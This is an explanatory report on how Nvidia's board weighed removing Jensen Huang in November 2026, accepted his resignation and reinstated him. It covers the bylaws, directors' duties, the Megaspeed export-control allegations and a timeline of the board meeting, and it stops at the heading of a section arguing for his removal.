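# How Nvidia's board considered removing Jensen Huang, accepted his resignation and reinstated him (November 2026)

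## Nvidia's board, its founder and the rules for removing a chief executive

On the night of 11 November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the supply of AI chips, met to decide whether to remove Jensen Huang, its co-founder and its only chief executive so far. The next day Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would run the company while the board looked for a permanent successor. On 23 November Nvidia announced that the directors had voted unanimously to reinstate him in all three positions. According to Reuters' *Nvidia board meets to decide CEO Huang's future as leadership crisis deepens* (2026), the deliberation followed press reports of two extramarital relationships, one with a company executive and one with a businesswoman whom US intelligence was investigating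 over shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. It first built them to draw images in video games. Training and running the neural networks behind modern AI takes the same kind of arithmetic, and AI is now a much larger business for Nvidia than games. In the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026, the company had revenue of $215.9 billion, 65% more than the year before, according to its *Annual Review* (2026). Data centres brought in $193.7 billion of that, about 90%, and gaming $16.0 billion. The same volume contains Nvidia's proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting.

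AI companies depend on Nvidia for more than chips. It designs processors, networking equipment and software as one system and sells them by the rack. Programmers write for that system through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which turned 20 in 2026. Code written for one generation of Nvidia chips runs on the next, but developers usually have to adapt it for a rival's hardware. Huang told shareholders in his letter that the confidence CUDA gives customers is one of the company's "deepest moats". Those customers include firms that rent out computing power, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the developers of the best-known AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some also rely on Nvidia for money, because it has backed companies that are building data centres to house its chips. Nick Ferres, chief investment officer at Vantage Point Asset Management, warned Reuters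 that a slowdown can be enough to turn a boom financed this way into a bust.

Nvidia had a market value of roughly $4 trillion on the night of the meeting, so each 1% move in its share price changed that value by about $40 billion.

### Huang's position

Huang, who was 63, founded Nvidia with two colleagues in 1993 and had been its president, chief executive and a board member for 33 years. In March 2026 he held 870.6 million shares, or 3.58% of the company, including those in family trusts and in a foundation on whose board he and his wife sit. At a company valuation of $4 trillion, that stake would be worth about $143 billion. The fund managers BlackRock and Vanguard each held more than 7%.

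His control of the company came more from the way he ran it. Dozens of executives reported directly to him, and he was also president, a title that at many companies belongs to the second in command. John Coffee, a specialist in corporate governance at Columbia Law School, told Cameron (2026), in *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?*, that Huang had "seemingly deliberately refused to create any number two". Coffee also said that Nvidia had no intermediate senior executives, which slightly overstates the case, since it had four executive officers besides Huang, including Kress, who had run its finances since 2013. But none of the four was an obvious successor, and investors doubted above all that anyone else could set the technology roadmap. They call this key-person risk, the loss a company would suffer if one individual left.

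Nvidia had told its shareholders little about how it would handle losing Huang. In the proxy statement of May 2026, under the heading "Senior Management Development", Nvidia argued that because so many senior managers worked directly with the chief executive, the board had "a pool of excellent candidates for future promotion". Huang chose which of those managers worked with the directors on important projects, and he briefed the board from time to time on their development. Nvidia did not name a successor or an emergency stand-in in that passage, or give a timetable. After their yearly self-assessment, the directors listed management development as a priority, alongside geopolitical risk, the supply chain and cybersecurity, but they still relied on Huang for much of what they knew about his possible replacements. The lack of a succession plan drew criticism in November.

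### The eleven directors

Ellen Ochoa resigned from Nvidia's board in July 2025, Robert Burgess died that December, and Persis Drell resigned in January 2026. That left ten directors. Nvidia added an eleventh, Suzanne Nora Johnson, with effect from 13 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

| Director | On the board since | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | Former managing director of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures |
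| Jensen Huang | 1993 | Co-founder, president and chief executive of Nvidia |
| Harvey Jones | 1993 | Former chief executive of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software |
| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | Venture partner at New Enterprise Associates |
| Mark Stevens | 2008 (and 1993–2006) | Former managing partner of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | Former chief executive of Pepsi-Cola North America |
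| Stephen Neal | 2019 | Lawyer, former chief executive of the law firm Cooley |
| John Dabiri | 2020 | Professor of engineering at the California Institute of Technology |
| Aarti Shah | 2020 | Former chief information and digital officer of Eli Lilly |
| Melissa Lora | 2023 | Former president of Taco Bell International |
| Suzanne Nora Johnson | 2026 | Former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs |

Nvidia classed everyone on this list except Huang as an independent director, meaning a board member who is not an employee and has no material tie to the company. The Nasdaq stock exchange's test for independence concerns relationships that would interfere with a director's judgment, and long acquaintance with the chief executive does not disqualify a director. Four of the ten independent directors had first joined the board in the 1990s, and two of those, Jones and Seawell, had also worked together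 at Synopsys. Nvidia disclosed that it employs Shah's son as well as Huang's son and daughter. Two of the veterans, Coxe and Stevens, each reported more than 30 million shares, worth over $5 billion at the November valuation. Their holdings gave them a strong reason to care about the share price, but not a clear reason to fire Huang or to keep him.

Nvidia's board had no chair. Neal was its lead independent director, which allowed him to convene the independent directors and made him their main channel to Huang on sensitive matters. He had spent much of his career as a trial lawyer and had advised other boards through internal and government investigations. When there is no chair, the chief executive presides at board meetings, and the lead director presides only if the chief executive is absent, so by default Huang would have presided over a discussion of his own dismissal. On 12 November,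 the board made Jones its first chair.

### Who can dismiss a chief executive

The chief executive of an American company is an officer, whom the board appoints and can dismiss. Under the bylaws that Nvidia restated on 12 March 2024, a majority of the directors in office can remove any officer at any time, "with or without cause". "Cause" usually means serious misconduct or neglect of duty. The directors did not need cause, so they could remove Huang because they had lost confidence in him, without establishing that any allegation against him was true.

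Removing Huang required the votes of six of the eleven directors in office. Ordinary business needs only a majority of the directors present, so four votes can carry a motion at a meeting with the minimum attendance of six. Because dismissing an officer takes a majority of all directors in office, an abstention or absence would have had the same effect as a vote for Huang. If Huang opposed his removal or took no part, six of the ten independent directors had to agree. The directors could not easily have avoided a meeting, because removing an officer by written consent requires every director's signature, and so would have required Huang's. Any two directors could call a meeting on 24 hours' notice.

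Huang could not have used his shares to block his dismissal, because shareholders do not vote on the dismissal of an officer. Nvidia's stock also carries one vote per share, so his 3.6% of the shares gave him only 3.6% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has a majority of the votes at Meta while owning a much smaller part of the company, because he holds a class of shares with ten votes each. Directors know that a founder with that much control can remove them if they turn against him. Huang could not even have forced a special meeting of shareholders on his own, because that requires 15% of the shares, held for at least a year. Based on the holdings in the proxy statement, BlackRock and Vanguard together had just under 15%.

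The board could not remove Huang as a director. Under the bylaws, only shareholders can do that, at a meeting held with at least ten days' notice. Removal with cause requires a majority of all outstanding votes, and removal without cause requires two-thirds, or about 16.1 billion of Nvidia's 24.2 billion shares. Shares that are not voted count against removal. In 2025 Nvidia's directors asked shareholders to abolish the company's remaining supermajority rules, but the proposal failed. The board could therefore have ended Huang's 33 years as chief executive in one evening, but he could have remained a director, with a vote on his successor, until as late as the 2027 annual meeting.

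Huang's resignation from both positions removed that difficulty. An officer's resignation needs nobody's approval and takes effect when the company receives it, unless the letter says otherwise. The resignation also made the reversal easy, because the remaining directors can fill a seat that falls vacant between annual meetings by majority vote. On 23 November the board could therefore restore Huang as a director as well as chief executive without asking the shareholders.

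### The duties behind the vote

The bylaws set how many directors had to agree, and the law of Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated, governed what they had to consider. Delaware directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director who voted out of friendship to keep a chief executive, knowing that the executive was harming the company, would breach the duty of loyalty even after reading the file carefully.

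Courts rarely punish directors for a decision that turns out badly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess directors who acted in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. A shareholder who sues has to show that one of those conditions was missing. The rule protected Nvidia's directors whether they fired Huang or kept him, as long as they met those conditions. Deciding too quickly or without enough information was a greater legal risk than choosing either option.

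The duty of oversight concerns what directors fail to do. It is part of the duty of loyalty, and the Delaware Court of Chancery set out its modern form in the *Caremark* case of 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal risks to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Plaintiffs find a breach hard to prove, because showing that the system worked badly is not enough. But directors who consciously disregard a red flag have not acted in good faith, and the business judgment rule does not protect them.

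At Nvidia the most sensitive of those legal risks was export controls, the US rules that require a licence to send certain goods, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. The rules still apply after the first sale. A chip lawfully exported to one country can reach a forbidden buyer through a reseller there, and a seller who knowingly takes part breaks the law. The controls also directly reduced Nvidia's sales. In the first half of fiscal 2026, the government tightened them on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That change automatically lowered the revenue target for executives' maximum bonus from $190 billion to $160 billion.

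The board's nominating and governance committee was responsible for overseeing this risk. Neal chaired it, and the other members were Jones, Dabiri, Lora and Stevens. It met three times in fiscal 2026 to cover trade compliance and other subjects, including director recruitment, shareholder proposals and government relations. Nvidia had no chief compliance officer, and department heads managed the risks in their own areas. A company may lawfully organise itself this way, and the directors could show that the committee had a written mandate and received regular reports from management. Whether that was enough would depend on what warnings about diverted chips the directors had received and how they responded.

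## The reports about Alice Huang and Megaspeed, and the board's first response

The New York Times published the first report on 29 October 2026, thirteen days before the board met to decide Jensen Huang's future. According to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026), the newspaper reported that US intelligence officials had identified Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, as passing information to officials in Beijing. Megaspeed was a buyer of Nvidia's AI chips. The newspaper also reported that she had developed a "close relationship" with Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related, and that President Trump had been briefed on the findings and had taken no action.

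Within a week, on 4 November, three Republican House committee chairmen, Brian Mast, John Moolenaar and Eric Crawford, wrote to Jensen Huang. They asked him to give a closed-door briefing on 18 November about the report and Nvidia's "security protocols against foreign adversary espionage", according to AsiaOne's *Key Republicans seek briefing from Nvidia CEO over Chinese spy allegations* (2026).

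More detailed reports followed on 6 and 7 November about an intelligence memo that had circulated among a small group of senior US officials in the spring, shortly before Trump travelled to Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping. TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) relayed a second New York Times report, which said US intelligence believed that China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency, had recruited Alice Huang to learn about American AI chips, and possibly to influence Jensen Huang to push for sales of Nvidia's most advanced processors to China. The report also said US agencies had kept her under electronic surveillance for at least a year. The Financial Times then reported, citing people familiar with the memo, that US intelligence believed Alice and Jensen Huang had had a romantic relationship, according to a summary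 by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

By the end of 7 November the main claims stood as follows.

| Claim | Basis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Alice Huang had met | A photograph from 2024 | Nvidia confirmed it and called their interactions "not unusual or unexpected" |
| Alice Huang passed information to Beijing | Unnamed US officials | China's foreign ministry called the reports "baseless"; she and Megaspeed did not answer ABC News |
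| China's Ministry of State Security recruited her | Unnamed people describing the memo | China denied it; the White House and the CIA declined to comment on the memo |
| She and Huang had a romantic relationship | Unnamed people describing the memo | Nvidia did not comment |
| She obtained Nvidia's secrets | No public evidence | Nvidia replied that its cloud customers in Asia receive only ordinary business information |

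Two newspapers described the memo, so it very probably exists. But both accounts are based on the same document, so the second does not make the memo's conclusions more likely to be true. The surveillance suggests that officials took their suspicion seriously, but it does not show what they learned. Sam (2026) noted in *US Intelligence Memo Claims Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Had Romantic Relationship* that no public evidence had established the alleged espionage operation.

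### How restricted chips can reach Chinese users

US officials had been looking into Megaspeed for at least a year before these reports because they suspected it of helping China get access to chips that export controls keep out of the country. The two main ways to do that are to ship the chips to China and to keep them abroad but let Chinese companies use them over the internet.

Smuggling usually starts with a lawful sale. A company in a country that may receive the chips orders servers containing them, often from a server manufacturer rather than Nvidia, and falsely states who will use them and where. The seller accepts the statement and ships the servers. The buyer then resells them or moves them to another country, and someone there forwards them to China without a US licence. Because the illegal shipment happens after the sale, a manufacturer can take part in the scheme without knowing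 it. Nvidia is a further step removed when it sells chips to a manufacturer that builds servers for other customers.

Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, described a separate case with some of these features in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the suspects were accused of misleading suppliers about the end users of servers made by Dell and Super Micro. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators were trying to find out whether they had gone on to other countries.

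The second method needs no false paperwork. A company installs the chips in a data centre outside China, in Malaysia for example, and rents out their computing power. A Chinese customer sends its code and data there, trains an AI model and downloads the result. The export controls restrict chip shipments, and no chip enters China in this arrangement. Megaspeed has been building data centres in Southeast Asia and renting their capacity to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, according to TechSpot.

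If Alibaba was using Megaspeed's chips remotely, those chips were still in Southeast Asia, so such use would not be evidence of smuggling. Smuggling would leave fewer chips running in Megaspeed's data centres than the company had imported. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's imports far exceeded what usage data showed, according to Crypto News Navigator, a website that summarises other outlets' stories. That gap could be due to smuggling or to chips that Megaspeed had bought but not yet switched on.

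### Megaspeed's purchases and the inquiries before November 2026

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese video-game company. 7Road spun it off five months after the Biden administration imposed controls on advanced chips, according to the Thai newspaper Thairath, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The buyer was a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, who appears to be the Alice Huang named in the later reports. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

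Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. It began buying Nvidia's chips in 2024, and through a Malaysian subsidiary it bought nearly $2 billion of the most advanced ones. The $2 billion figure comes from a New York Times investigation of October 2025, as relayed by the cryptocurrency news site CryptoRank. The chips went into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese clients remotely. Young data-centre companies often borrow heavily to buy chips, so a small cash balance does not prove that Megaspeed was a front for anyone. But the company had not explained where the money came from, and many people in the industry were surprised that a firm with no visible track record could place such large orders.

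The timing of the orders also attracted attention because, according to Crypto News Navigator, Megaspeed completed most of its purchases of Nvidia processors in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a permit system for chip exports to Southeast Asia was due to start. Trump later scrapped that system. An honest buyer would also have had reason to hurry, because the permits could have delayed any data centre in the region.

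Four days after the New York Times investigation appeared, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to investigate Megaspeed, including any ties to American chip companies. Cotton wrote that:

- the sales had begun after Nvidia met a former Chinese state-media reporter who held executive roles at Megaspeed;
- they came to nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year;
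- some of the chips had passed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions;
- US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre;
- Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia in the summer of 2025, once Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on chip smuggling.

Cotton took these details from the newspaper, so his letter does not independently confirm them. He also called 7Road a government-owned cloud company, while Bloomberg described it as a game company. The boxed chips are the most concrete item on the list, but they could just as easily have been waiting for installation as for shipment to China.

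Cotton also mentioned near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, whose few employees rarely saw the company's executives. A year later, on 11 November 2026, CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) reported that the company's unusual footprint was raising questions about whether it was a front for the Chinese government. TechSpot reported that Alice Huang belonged to a group of companies and investors around Shanghai and Zhejiang province that had moved from mobile games into data centres with the help of connections to Shanghai officials. According to TechSpot, the group had also invested in a cybersecurity subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a major maker of military technology.

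None of the official inquiries had led to a public finding against Megaspeed by December 2025. The US Commerce Department was examining the company but had not put it on a trade restriction list or told Nvidia to stop doing business with it. Malaysia's trade ministry had so far seen no clear evidence of violations. Singapore police had detained Huang Le for questioning and restricted her travel. They later released her, and she was assisting their investigation. Nvidia had also looked into Megaspeed and found no evidence of wrongdoing, according to InternetUA, and Megaspeed denied breaking the rules.

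### Why the directors had to act

An extramarital affair is usually a private matter. This one concerned the board because the woman in the reports worked for a customer, because US intelligence suspected her of spying, and because the customer was under investigation for possible breaches of export controls.

If the reports were right, Huang had a personal relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. A chief executive can favour a customer in ways that are hard to detect, for instance by delivering scarce chips early or discouraging compliance staff from asking awkward questions. No public evidence shows that Huang did either, and Nvidia did not depend on Megaspeed, which accounted for about 2% of its data-centre sales. But the relationship would weaken Nvidia's own inquiry into Megaspeed, because the employees who cleared the customer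 ultimately worked for Huang. Normally, an executive with such a conflict discloses it to the board, and somebody else takes over decisions about the customer. In their first statements, the directors did not mention any such disclosure by Huang.

The suspicion of spying raised a different problem, because Huang could have been an intelligence target without doing anything wrong. He knew Nvidia's product plans and had influence in Washington. In January 2026 he had persuaded Trump to clear the way for sales of advanced chips to China in return for a 25% share for the US government, according to ABC News. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who leads the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, told the New York Times that this kind of power made Huang "someone you'd want to influence". A secret affair would also have made him easier to blackmail.

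But there are reasons to doubt that Alice Huang shaped Jensen Huang's views on China. Nvidia makes money from every chip it sells there, so he already had a reason to argue for more sales. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that customers do not ask the company to press Washington on China policy. He also pointed out that Beijing had promoted domestic rivals such as Huawei and strictly limited imports of Nvidia's data-centre products. Beijing would be unlikely to do this while campaigning for more of those products, unless it wanted only the most advanced chips and was protecting its own industry from the rest.

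Nvidia's legal exposure depended largely on whether it had known, or had chosen not to find out, where its chips were going. If investigators found that chips had gone to China, a close relationship between Huang and a Megaspeed executive would make it harder for Nvidia to argue that it had not known. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, made this connection on 18 November in a letter to Kress, by then interim chief executive. He wrote that the reported events "raise questions about the company's compliance with existing federal law" on technology exports, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.

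The directors' own legal exposure came from their duty of oversight. A national newspaper and a senator had both publicly raised concerns about Megaspeed in October 2025. Nvidia's internal inquiry would help the directors show that they had not ignored those warnings, provided they had asked for its findings and examined them. Only a small group of officials, however, had seen the intelligence memo. Nvidia told ABC News it was confident the government would tell it about any person who threatened American industry, which implies that nobody had warned it about Alice Huang. The directors could not have knowingly ignored a warning that never reached them, but from 29 October they could read about the suspicion in the newspaper.

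### The statements of 8 and 10 November

For ten days Nvidia responded publicly only through its spokespeople. They presented Jensen Huang's contact with Alice Huang as ordinary business, saying that he "talks with thousands of customer executives every year".

On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia's board issued a short statement announcing an independent investigation "in light of recent reporting" that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. A committee of independent directors (the investigating committee) would oversee it with help from outside counsel. The directors said they had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised", but promised to examine all available information. They said Huang supported the review and would cooperate, and that the board had "confidence in Jensen and his leadership team".

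The directors described Huang as the target of an operation and did not raise the possibility that he had done anything wrong. They did not mention Alice Huang, Megaspeed, export controls or a conflict of interest. Their promise to look at all available information could cover those subjects, but the only reason they gave for the investigation was the alleged intelligence effort.

[CEO] emailed [Company]'s employees the same day, and the company published the email as *A Message to Our Company*. "I was unfaithful to my wife," he wrote, adding that there was no excuse for it. He apologised to his family, his colleagues, the board, and the company's partners and shareholders, and said he had fallen short of his responsibility to be worthy of their trust. On the national security concerns, he wrote only that he supported the investigation and would cooperate fully.

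In the email, Jensen Huang confirmed an affair but named no one, so he did not confirm the reports about Alice Huang. He also did not say whether the affair involved a customer or an employee, which the directors most needed to know to judge whether he had a conflict of interest. Three days later CBS News stated as fact that the affair had been with Alice Huang. He did not deny in the email that he had passed on company information. He denied it on 1 December, when he told a congressional panel that he had never given her anything confidential or sensitive, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026).

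The board expressed its confidence in Huang before the investigation had begun. Its claim that it had "no reason to believe" secrets had leaked is easier to defend, because it described only what the directors knew at that moment. By expressing confidence in Huang, the directors took a position on the man whose conduct was to be investigated, even though the investigators would report to them. They did have a practical reason to reassure people, because the markets would open the next morning, and investors might have concluded that Huang was about to go if the board had announced an investigation of him and said nothing in his favour. But the directors could have achieved much the same by saying that he would stay in his post during the investigation, without vouching for him.

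On Tuesday 10 November the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to lead the investigation. Kim was a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan. Nvidia announced the appointment in one sentence, in the name of the independent directors alone. They promised a "thorough and independent investigation" and did not repeat that they had confidence in Huang.

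## The board meeting of 11 November

On Wednesday 11 November, the day after the independent directors hired their investigators, the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had also had an extramarital relationship with one of his direct reports, an Nvidia executive. Its account came from five people who had worked at Nvidia. Two of them said that somebody had filmed the pair during Nvidia's developer conference in March, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia board reportedly preparing to oust Jensen Huang after second affair report*, so the directors had something specific to check. Huang neither confirmed nor denied the relationship. When the newspaper reached him by phone, he said, "I don't think you should be talking to me directly," and hung up.

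The Wall Street Journal soon reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia was preparing to fire Huang. Bloomberg cited one person who said the board was already working with an outside firm to identify replacements, and reported that the directors were considering a temporary chief executive. Semafor reported that some directors wanted Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, for that role.

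Three more news organisations reported that the directors were meeting that evening to decide Huang's future. Reuters cited one source, and CNN cited two in a story that BNN Bloomberg republished as *Nvidia board meets to decide CEO Huang's future, source says* (2026). The Financial Times also reported a late meeting, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026). None of the sources was named, so some of the outlets may have relied on the same people.

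### The hours without a public decision

Nobody has published when the meeting began or ended. The American press placed it in the evening, but Nvidia's headquarters are in California, three hours behind New York, so it may have begun there in the afternoon. Reuters described it as under way at 9:30 pm New York time.

Nvidia had announced nothing by just after 8 am in London the next morning, according to *Jensen Huang's fate hangs on Nvidia's board after overnight meeting* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two hours later, *Jensen Huang's looming ouster triggers an AI earthquake* (Basu, 2026) reported that there was still no decision. Nvidia disclosed Huang's resignation at 8:52 am in New York in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automated summary of the filing.

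| New York | London | California | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 pm, 11 November | After 9 pm | After 1 pm | The Wall Street Journal reports that Nvidia is preparing to fire Huang |
| 8:11 pm | 1:11 am, 12 November | 5:11 pm | CNN reports that the board is meeting that evening |
| 9:30 pm | 2:30 am | 6:30 pm | Reuters updates its story and describes the meeting as under way |
| 3:03 am, 12 November | 8:03 am | 12:03 am, 12 November | Stanciuc reports that Nvidia has announced no decision |
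| 5:05 am | 10:05 am | 2:05 am | Basu reports that there is still no decision |
| 8:52 am | 1:52 pm | 5:52 am | Nvidia files notice of Huang's resignation |

The directors had already accepted Huang's resignation when the two morning articles appeared. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang's Resignation* (2026) reported that, according to the filing, they did so on 11 November. Even in California, that date ended at 3 am New York time, so the decision stayed private for almost six hours at least.

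The directors could wait to report the resignation, because US rules give a company four business days to disclose its chief executive's departure. They also had to arrange for someone to run Nvidia. The filing became public 38 minutes before the stock market opened.

CNN's sources said Trump administration insiders expected the meeting to end with Huang's removal, and Basu wrote that the White House knew about the deliberations.

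### What had changed since Sunday

Three days before the meeting, the board had expressed confidence in Huang. Basu attributed the change to the report of a second relationship. Until that report, Trump, the board and leading figures in Silicon Valley had supported Huang.

The timing fits that explanation, but Huang's position may have begun to weaken earlier. On Tuesday the independent directors had announced their choice of investigators without restating their confidence in him. Trump called Huang the same day and urged him to stay, according to EconoTimes, which relayed a New York Times report based on two people briefed on the call. Trump would have had little reason to urge this unless Huang's departure already seemed possible, though he might have been responding only to press speculation. Nvidia may also have known about the second allegation before it became public, because the New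 York Times asked the company for comment.

Later accounts suggest that the directors had also stopped trusting what Huang told them. *Wired* reported that he had lied to the board about his relationship with Alice Huang, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Jensen Huang Says That "No Story Has Been More Tortured" than His*. On 18 November Harvey Jones, by then the board's chair, told employees that the directors had acted because of Huang's personal conduct and a "lack of candor", according to Tian (2026) in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*. When the directors reinstated Huang five days later, they said they were satisfied about his candour.

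If Wired's report is correct, the directors may have given their support on Sunday because they believed something untrue. That would have mattered more at Nvidia than at most companies, since the board depended on Huang for much of what it knew about his managers. His email to employees that day had not said how many relationships there had been, so the second report did not contradict it. But anyone who had read the email as a full confession now had reason to doubt that it was complete.

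### Why a relationship with a subordinate was different

The directors could not find out whether Alice Huang had been spying without classified information, which they did not have. The new report concerned how Jensen Huang had used his position inside the company. The directors could investigate that themselves by questioning two Nvidia employees, without waiting for the government.

A chief executive influences a direct report's pay, assignments and promotion. The subordinate may not feel free to refuse a romantic relationship or to end it, and colleagues may suspect favouritism whether or not there is any. Either problem can lead to legal claims against the company. Employers often move the subordinate to another manager, but this doesn't remove the conflict when every manager ultimately works for the chief executive.

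According to TechSpot, Nvidia's code of conduct tells employees to avoid conflicts of interest, including those from personal relationships. Under that rule, the problem was the conflict of interest, not the affair itself. The rule also applied to Huang's roughly 60 direct reports, and the directors would have found it hard to enforce against them if they ignored it in his case. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said the report made it "much tougher for the board to leave him in position", according to Inquisitr. Other boards had removed chief executives for less. Tian cites Boeing, which removed Harry Stonecipher in 2005 over a consensual affair that violated its code of conduct.

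### The choices open to the directors

The directors could dismiss Huang, negotiate his resignation, put him on leave, reprimand him or wait. No published account lists the options they discussed, but Bloomberg's report of a possible temporary chief executive suggests that they considered alternatives to immediately appointing a permanent successor.

The board could end Huang's tenure without his agreement only by dismissing him. Six votes were enough, but he would have remained a director. The investigating committee had no findings yet. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, expected the board to act "as soon as they have proof" that Huang had broken the law or company policy, according to Daily Maverick's *Nvidia board meets to decide CEO Huang's future, source says* (2026). The bylaws did not require proof, but if the directors had fired the founder over newspaper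 reports that later turned out to be wrong, they would have struggled to defend the decision to shareholders.

A negotiated resignation would also remove Huang from the board, and the directors would not have to state publicly what he had done. It required his cooperation, which he had more reason to give if he expected to lose a vote. But shareholders would not know whether he had left by choice.

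The directors could also have put him on leave during the investigation. Employees could then have spoken to the investigators without their chief executive in the building, and the board could have brought him back if the allegations proved false. Nvidia would still have needed an interim chief executive, possibly for a long time. The investigation had not finished by 4 December, according to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026).

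If the directors had only allegations that night, putting Huang on leave was probably the best choice, because it would have protected the investigation without prejudging the result. The argument for leave was weaker if he had already admitted the second relationship to them, or if they had already concluded that he had lied. In either case, they would not have needed the investigation's findings to decide that they had lost confidence in him.

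A reprimand would have let Nvidia keep Huang in charge. The directors could have cut his pay, removed him from decisions about Megaspeed and appointed a chair to supervise him more closely. But they would have had to trust him to disclose any other conflicts, and they doubted his candour.

The directors could have legally defended waiting for the investigators' findings, provided they had informed themselves and had a reason for the delay. But the press reports made waiting harder in practice. After the Wall Street Journal's story, Huang would have been running a company that was widely expected to fire him, with quarterly results due in six days. If the directors had stayed silent, the full board's most recent public statement about him would still have been Sunday's expression of confidence.

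### What happened in the meeting

No director has publicly described the meeting in detail. It is not known who attended, how long it lasted, or whether Huang took part and presided.

Jones made the fullest on-the-record statement, on Nvidia's earnings call on 17 November. He said the board had "unanimously accepted" Huang's resignation, according to Hanson, in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*. Jones called the resignation voluntary and said it had followed the disclosure of behaviour "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms". He did not say who had disclosed it, so he could have meant Huang or the press. He also refused questions about the circumstances.

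Jones's account establishes that the directors agreed to Huang's departure, but not whether they had voted, or were about to vote, to dismiss him. Huang did not need their approval to resign, so their acceptance was mainly a public sign that they were united.

Semafor published a more detailed account on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter. It reported that at least one director had contacted Huang before the meeting and pressed him to resign. One of Semafor's sources said Huang was told to prepare his resignation or possibly be fired, according to Raw Story's *Insiders sharply undercut MAGA-friendly CEO's blockbuster testimony* (2026). Spokespeople for Nvidia and Huang did not immediately comment, and the board has never said publicly whether it sought his departure.

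Earlier that day Huang had told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he resigned voluntarily and that "the board did not ask me to leave". His testimony and Semafor's report can both be literally true, because a director who urges the chief executive to go does not necessarily speak for the whole board. But if Huang knew that he might be fired that evening, he had limited choice. Tian wrote that Huang stepped down "under pressure from his board", which fits Semafor's account better than "voluntarily" does. To settle the point, investigators would need to know whether the director who contacted Huang was acting for colleagues. Senators have talked about subpoenaing the directors, who could tell them.

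### How accurate the reports were

Most of the reports published on 11 November proved right, at least in substance.

| Report | What followed |
|---|---|
| Huang had a relationship with an executive who reported to him (New York Times) | Huang testified that he had resigned over a relationship with an Nvidia employee |
| Nvidia was preparing to fire him (Wall Street Journal) | He resigned the same day; Semafor later reported that he had been warned he might be fired |
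| The board was meeting that evening on his future (Reuters, CNN, Financial Times) | The SEC filing dates the board's acceptance of his resignation to 11 November |
| The board was considering a temporary chief executive (Bloomberg) | Nvidia appointed one the next morning |
| Some directors favoured Kress as interim chief executive (Semafor) | Kress got the job |
| An outside firm was identifying replacements (Bloomberg) | Nvidia announced a search but did not mention a firm |

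The Wall Street Journal's report is the hardest to judge, because Nvidia never fired Huang. But the newspaper had reported that the company was preparing to fire him, and his resignation could have made that unnecessary. The report may also have made his departure more likely. Once investors and employees had read that the board was about to remove him, Huang had less to gain by fighting to stay, and the directors would have found it harder to keep him.

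Bloomberg's report about the outside firm remains unconfirmed. On 12 November Nvidia announced that the board "is initiating a search", which suggests the formal search had not yet begun, though the firm could already have been compiling names.

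## The case for removing Huang and the case for keeping him

Nvidia's bylaws allowed its directors to dismiss Jensen Huang without cause, and the business judgment rule also protected an informed decision to keep him. The law therefore left them to decide what was best for the company. Stacy Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, told CNBC that "Jensen is Nvidia", because the company owed its position to decisions Huang had made ten years earlier. But he thought Huang's reported relationship with a direct report made it much harder for the board to keep him. Chris Beauchamp, chief market analyst at the trading firm IG, said that Huang's "fate is sealed", according to Inquisitr.

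### The case for removal

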